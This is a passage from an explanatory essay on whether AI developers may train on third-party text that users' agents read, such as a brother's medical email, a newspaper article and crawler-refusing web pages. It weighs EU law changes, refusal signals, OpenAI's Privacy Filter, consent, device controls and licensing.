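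The clinic can do this analysis before it connects anything, and can negotiate a contract that forbids training. Ana can't negotiate, and the household exemption probably means she doesn't have to ask. The developer is best placed to do the analysis for her inbox, but it also has the most to gain from a lenient answer.

### A change that isn't law yet

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to settle the argument about legitimate interests. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, includes a new Article 88c that would confirm legitimate interests as a ground for training AI. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, welcomes this change in *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) because legal uncertainty had held back European developers.

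National governments changed their minds about the new article. In April 2026, a draft compromise among them explicitly opposed it, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But on 21 October, the Council of the EU, which represents the governments, agreed a negotiating position that includes the rule as Article 88bis. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against.

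The rule has not been adopted. White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations can start only when the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. An amendment to the AI Act from the same reform has been in force since July 2026, but it didn't make this change to the GDPR.

In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb attacks the Council's text as "digital expropriation". It points out that the rule would reach people who have never been customers of an AI company, and data from decades ago, which fits the brother's old emails, and it argues that companies' interests would automatically prevail. Cornelißen disagrees, arguing that the developer would still have to weigh its interests against the data subject's, because the new article refers back to the existing ground, and that the right to object would apply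 to all AI processing whatever the ground. On that reading, the article would settle that training can rest on legitimate interests, which many regulators already accept, and the brother could still make his argument about private mail.

The bigger change for him may be to Article 9. As Cornelißen describes it, the Council would tolerate residual health data in training sets if the developer didn't collect them on purpose. A developer that found such data would have to delete them or, if that were technically impossible, keep them out of the model's output and away from others.

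This exception seems to have been written for scraped web pages, where a diagnosis turns up occasionally among billions of sentences. A diagnosis in someone's inbox is harder to call incidental, because any developer should expect to find several there. The developer could reply that it wanted examples of ordinary correspondence and wasn't looking for illnesses. If regulators accepted that, the brother's protection would depend on whether the developer looked hard enough to find his diagnosis before training began.

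## What could replace the missing consent?

Ana can't consent for her brother or the newspaper, and a developer can't realistically ask everyone whose words an agent reads. The developer could still respect refusals people have posted, remove personal details, leave other people's text out of training, ask the people it can reach, or pay for the text it uses.

### Refusals posted by site owners

Two lines in robots.txt can refuse GPTBot access to a whole site, but they don't cover other visitors, such as Ana's agent. Owners also have to know which crawlers to name. In Lawenda's study of European websites, 20% to 42% of the sites that refused AI crawlers by name listed only one company's crawlers, depending on the country.

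Newer signals let owners refuse a particular use of their content rather than a particular visitor. With the TDM Reservation Protocol, an owner can reserve text and data mining rights in a separate file, in a page's code or in the information the server sends with the page. Content Signals, which Cloudflare introduced in 2025, let an owner add a line such as "ai-train=no" to robots.txt. These signals suit agents better because an owner's objection to training applies no matter who fetched the page. But few owners use the TDM protocol, which was the main signal in less than 2% of refusals in every country Lawenda studied.

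Lawenda's crawler visited 3.4 million working sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. The share of sites refusing AI training ranged from 0.7% in Germany to 3.8% in the Czech Republic. Lawenda estimated who had written each refusal by comparing the files with the templates of companies that build and host websites. Those companies' default settings accounted for 15% to 78% of refusals, depending on the country.

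The Czech rate of 3.8% depends largely on Shoptet, a platform for online shops. A refusal appeared on 23 of 25 sampled Shoptet shops between August and September 2026, apparently because a single software release turned it on by default. Without that default, the Czech rate would be 0.8%. Across the platforms studied, 60% to 95% of a platform's sites carried a refusal when it was on by default, and at most 2.1% did when owners had to switch it on.

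A Czech shopkeeper may therefore have refused training the same way Ana may have agreed to it, by leaving a default setting unchanged. Lawenda calls this "delegated consent" and notes that the law hasn't settled whether such a default counts as the copyright owner's decision. One reason to treat the two defaults differently is that a developer can ask later for text it wrongly left out, but it can't easily undo training on text it wrongly took.

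The low rates also don't show that most owners are happy with training, since hardly anyone refuses when they have to switch on a setting to do so. The rates are probably underestimates. Lawenda took the lists of sites from Common Crawl, a web archive that many AI developers use, so sites that block its crawler were often missing. In a random sample of Slovak domains, 4.3% of working sites refused training, compared with 2.9% on the Slovak list.

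Image owners refuse in even more ways, according to *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025), which examined CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion image links with captions. The paper estimates that about 122 million of CommonPool's English samples carry a copyright notice. Most of the notices were in data attached to the image file, so a developer that checked only captions would have missed more than nine in ten of them. Among samples from the 50 largest domains, 60% came from sites whose terms prohibit scraping.

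CommonPool distributes links, so its users have to download the images again, normally without identifying themselves as an AI crawler. Of the images on sites whose robots.txt mentioned GPTBot, 93% were on sites that excluded it completely. Of the images on sites whose robots.txt had a rule for visitors in general, only 4% were on sites that excluded them completely. CommonPool's users could therefore collect images from sites that had refused the best-known AI crawlers, much as Ana's agent can read her third page.

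The person who controls a site may also be neither the author of its content nor the person it describes. Lee and colleagues found that almost half the images from the largest domains were stored with hosting or delivery companies, whose terms reveal little about what a photographer wanted. Similarly, Ana's brother is the subject of the online fundraiser his friend wrote, but the fundraising company controls robots.txt and can allow GPTBot without either man's consent.

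A site's refusal can work after an agent has visited only if the developer stores the page's address with its text and checks the site's signals before training. OpenAI promised publishers a version of this for pages that came through Atlas. The check would fail if Ana pasted a paragraph into the chat, because the text would arrive without the page's address.

### Masking personal details

In *Clear privacy choices, with protections built in*, OpenAI promises to remove personal identifiers from training sets "wherever possible". OpenAI (2025) says it separates conversations from users' accounts and uses a tool called Privacy Filter to mask personal information in training data. It has since released a version of the tool that anyone can download.

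Privacy Filter is a small language model that labels text instead of writing it. It marks each word or part of a word as one of eight kinds of private information, or as none of them. The eight are names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web links, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Other software can then replace the private information with placeholders.

The error rates in de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, vary a great deal with the text:

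| Test | Personal information found | Flagged text that was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial texts in six European languages, with corrected labels | 98% | 97% |
| Artificial medical and legal questions | 80% | 41% |
| The same questions, after extra training on a tenth of the examples | 96% | 96% |
| Short English sentences with a clue such as "my number is" before the detail | 86% | 95% |
| The same details with no clue | 58% | 82% |

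The 41% is less alarming than it looks because only the questioner's details are labeled as personal in that dataset. The filter's score therefore fell when it masked other people's details, even though Ana's brother would want his masked.

Even with the best result, a filter that finds 98.1% of identifying words, an email containing 20 of them would be fully masked only about 68% of the time if the misses are independent. Real misses probably cluster in difficult passages, so more emails might be fully masked, but each of the others would reveal more.

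An outside evaluation gave lower scores. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) tested the filter's public version on 32 datasets and counted a detection only if it matched the labelled text exactly. The filter averaged 0.78 for email addresses, 0.49 for postal addresses and 0.40 for people's names, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. In artificial medical text, it found 82% of the personal information, while GPT-4o, an older but much larger model, found 95%, so a developer could apparently miss less by paying for a larger model.

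Uppala also reports scores near zero for names in Ukrainian and Persian, although in OpenAI's own tests the filter found 89% of personal details in Russian and 86% in Arabic. Part of the gap may be because Uppala used general writing, which mentions many public figures, and OpenAI built the filter to ignore public figures.

All these percentages depend on what the data's labellers counted as personal. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, had a language model relabel two datasets under a single set of detailed definitions. In one dataset, for five kinds of number, including passport and credit card numbers, 59% to 86% of the positive examples appeared only under the original labels. For example, "YV9022888" in a reminder to "bring your YV9022888" was originally labelled as a passport number, although the sentence doesn't mention a passport. In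 the other dataset, the new labels mainly added examples, such as IP addresses inside web links.

Perfect detection still wouldn't make the brother anonymous, because none of the eight categories covers illness. De Bourcy and colleagues explain that the filter often keeps context that isn't strongly linked to a person. In the example OpenAI published with the release, the filter masks the names, phone number and launch date in a business email but leaves the discussion of a revised timeline for the "Q2 rollout", so a colleague could probably guess who wrote it.

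Suppose the brother's disease affects one person in 10,000 and his email mentions his town, which has 50,000 people. About five of them would have the disease. If the email also reveals that he has a sister and that his daughter has had a genetic test, it may describe only him. The filter might mask the town, but in the test with clues it found only 41% of addresses, its weakest category. Removing the diagnosis as well would protect him much better, but would also remove much of what a developer could learn from the email.

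De Bourcy and colleagues at OpenAI write that the filter is not "an anonymization or compliance guarantee" and recommend keeping human review for sensitive material such as medical records. That review could mean a stranger reads the brother's email to make sure a model doesn't learn from it.

### Leaving other people's text out

A developer could instead train only on what Ana typed and what her agent did. The software running the agent has to handle her messages, the agent's requests and the fetched material as separate items, so the developer could label each item by source and discard the fetched material before training.

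That alone would miss the agent's summary of the email, which contains the diagnosis, and any web search it made while helping her that mentions it. OpenAI's exclusion for Gmail has this gap, because it doesn't cover what ChatGPT includes in its response. A stricter rule would also discard any answer or request that draws on excluded text. Ana might still type "my brother has just been diagnosed", but then she would be describing her own life in her own words.

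Removing third parties' content makes the training data less useful to the developer, because an agent's actions often make little sense without the page it was reading. If the agent clicks the wrong button on a hospital's booking form, the next model won't learn much from a record of the click unless the record includes the form. Developers can keep the form in the example but train the model to predict only the agent's actions. This makes the model less likely to memorise the form, but the developer still copies and uses it.

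A developer can train agents on substitutes for third-party content. It can build imitation inboxes and websites, as researchers already do to test agents, or pay people to write messages to each other for training. OpenAI said in 2025 that it increasingly uses its own models to generate training data. A developer could also learn from facts that contain no third-party text, such as whether a task succeeded or a page failed to load. Imitations are tidier than real inboxes, so agents trained on them would probably handle unusual cases less well. Developers could measure this difference, and a developer that wants to train on real mail should be able to show it.

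Excluding whole sources is simpler. A developer could leave out connected mail accounts and every page the agent reads while signed in. OpenAI says it takes steps to exclude sources with restricted access from the web data it collects itself. Applying the same rule to what its users' agents fetch would exclude the newspaper article. The rule would sometimes exclude too much, such as a shop's ordinary product descriptions seen by a signed-in customer. It would also miss an email that Ana uploads as a screenshot and an open page about her brother.

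Processing on Ana's computer could keep the text from reaching the developer. Privacy Filter is small enough to run on a laptop, so an app could replace names with placeholders before sending an email to a larger model, then put the names back in the answer. The app couldn't hide the diagnosis, because Ana wants that explained. Keeping the diagnosis on her computer would require a language model that runs there. Apple's new Core AI framework lets developers put full-scale language models on Apple devices.

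Local models are usually weaker than those on a developer's servers, and they use the laptop's memory and battery. The developer also loses the data it would use to find faults. And "on the device" describes only where the model runs, so Ana would still need to know that the app doesn't upload her conversations afterwards.

### Asking the other people

A developer could train only on conversations in which everyone has agreed to it. California already requires everyone's consent to record a confidential call, and this would apply the same rule to training. It would protect the brother even if Ana never thought about him.

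It would also leave developers with very little group conversation. In a chat of eight people who each have a 5% chance of opting in, the chance that all eight do is about one in 26 billion. If training were on by default and 80% of people left it on, all eight would have it on about 17% of the time, though some of them might never have noticed the setting. Developers could use a larger share of emails between two people. Once Ana had opted in, the chance that her brother had too would be 5%, assuming they decide independently.

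The developer would need to recognise the brother's address and check whether he had agreed. If he had no account, the developer would have to write to him or leave his email out. Leaving it out is easier and avoids the unwanted messages that got Twoo into trouble. Even if everyone in the conversation agreed, that wouldn't cover the brother's doctor, who is only mentioned in the email.

Senders could also refuse in advance. Their mail apps could add a machine-readable line to each message, like the one in Content Signals, telling developers not to train on the message. This would work only if the line survived forwarding and developers respected it. If a large mail company added the line by default, the refusal would be as hard to interpret as those of the Czech shops, but it would protect far more people than a setting each sender had to find.

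On 2 October 2026 Apple announced new limits on Full Disk Access, a macOS permission meant for programs such as backup software. The permission also gives programs access to a user's mail, messages and browsing history. Apple said users would be able to grant it only "with very explicit user action", according to Bloomberg's *Apple to Tighten Mac Data Controls in Guard Against AI Agents* (2026). In *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that Apple also warned that such access to communication apps can compromise the privacy of the people users communicate with.

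Test versions followed in November. The Mac now suggests choosing particular folders (Tsai, 2026, *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*). To grant access to everything, a user has to approve each type of data separately and then enter a password. For tools that control other apps, a user can allow access to Mail but not Messages (Hackett, 2026, *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*). In a December version, the prompts also show how many emails or messages an app could read, according to Levytam (2026) in *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access to Specific Private*.

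A number like 40,000 might make Ana stop and think, but the prompt would help her brother more if it added that other people wrote most of those messages. She would still make the decision alone. The prompt also covers only access, so she can't use it to let an agent read her mail while forbidding training on it. Permissions granted earlier stay in effect, and the Mac's prompts don't apply to an agent that reaches her mailbox through a cloud service instead of her computer.

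The maker of a messaging app can protect both sides of a conversation. In May 2025 Signal began blocking screenshots by default in its Windows 11 app, because Microsoft's Recall feature regularly took screenshots so that users could search them later. Signal used a Windows feature designed to stop people copying films. Messages to someone using the app therefore stayed out of Recall unless the recipient turned the protection off.

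That is a better default for him, but he still doesn't control it, and he can't see whether his friend has changed it. Blocking screen capture can also interfere with tools that disabled people use, and it doesn't stop an agent that gets the text another way. Signal's disappearing messages give him a little more control, since he can set a timer that deletes a message from both devices. That would keep the message from an agent his friend installs next year, but not from one already running today.

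### Paying and bargaining

Authors can charge for permission, and large publishers already negotiate their own deals. Jurcys and Fenwick describe one in which Perplexity licensed articles from USA Today and more than 200 local newspapers, partly for use in its Comet browser. A similar deal could cover copies that reach a developer through subscribers, if the contract permits training.

Someone with a small blog can't hire a lawyer to negotiate over a few dollars. Under a collective licence, one organisation licenses many authors' work and shares out the money, as GEMA does for German songwriters. But the organisation can license only what its members have entrusted to it, and many web pages have no named author. Some countries, including the Nordic ones, let such organisations license certain uses on behalf of non-members, who can usually opt out. This covers authors nobody can find, but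 someone else still agrees for them. Unlike Ana, the organisation represents authors, has legal authority and collects money for them, so the arrangement is easier to defend. An author who objects to training at any price still has to find out about the licence and opt out.

Jurcys and Fenwick propose "agentic copyright", in which AI agents negotiate for authors and users over access, credit and payment. Their subtitle refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people can bargain to an efficient result when doing so takes little enough time and money. An author could tell an agent to allow training on old recipes for a small fee but never on unpublished stories. When Ana's agent opened a recipe, it could agree on terms with the author's agent before the developer kept a copy.

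They expect new problems, including agents that misunderstand each other, get into conflicts or collude on prices, so they want legal rules, technical controls and outside supervision. They also anticipate the objection that a single work adds very little to a model. If a developer had $100 million for a billion documents, each document would earn ten cents. Automated bargaining might make such small payments worth collecting, but they wouldn't provide a living. An agent also can't pay an author it can't identify, and an impostor could claim payment for someone else's page.

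Payment works less well for privacy. The developer could offer the brother money for his emails, and if he understood the offer and accepted, he would have consented for himself. Paying Ana instead would not secure his consent, and it would give her a reason to overlook him.

### Which remedy fits which item?

| Remedy | Newspaper article | Brother's email | Open page that refuses GPTBot |
|---|---|---|---|
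| Refusal signals | Work if the newspaper posts one and the developer checks it | No common signal exists for email | Work if the developer applies the refusal to what agents fetch |
| Masking personal details | Doesn't address copying | Reduces the risk, but leaves the diagnosis | Helps only people named on the page |
| Leaving out all fetched text | Works, if answers based on it are also left out | Works, on the same condition | Works, on the same condition |
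| Leaving out mail and signed-in pages | Works | Works, unless Ana pastes or uploads it | Doesn't apply |
| Processing on the device | Works if nothing is uploaded later | Works, on the same condition | Works, on the same condition |
| Asking everyone | Practical, because the newspaper is easy to contact | Practical for the brother, but not for everyone he mentions | The owner has already refused, but may not be the author |
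| Controls on Ana's computer | Little help with a cloud browser | Help only if she keeps the agent out of her mail | Little help with a cloud browser |
| Payment | Fits best, through a direct or collective licence | Fits only if the brother himself agrees | Possible if the developer can find the author |

A licence is the most natural solution for the article, because the newspaper may well want to sell one and the developer could then use the text openly. For the open page, the developer mainly needs to check the refusal again before training. It would be better to leave the email out, which would also protect the doctor and the daughter.
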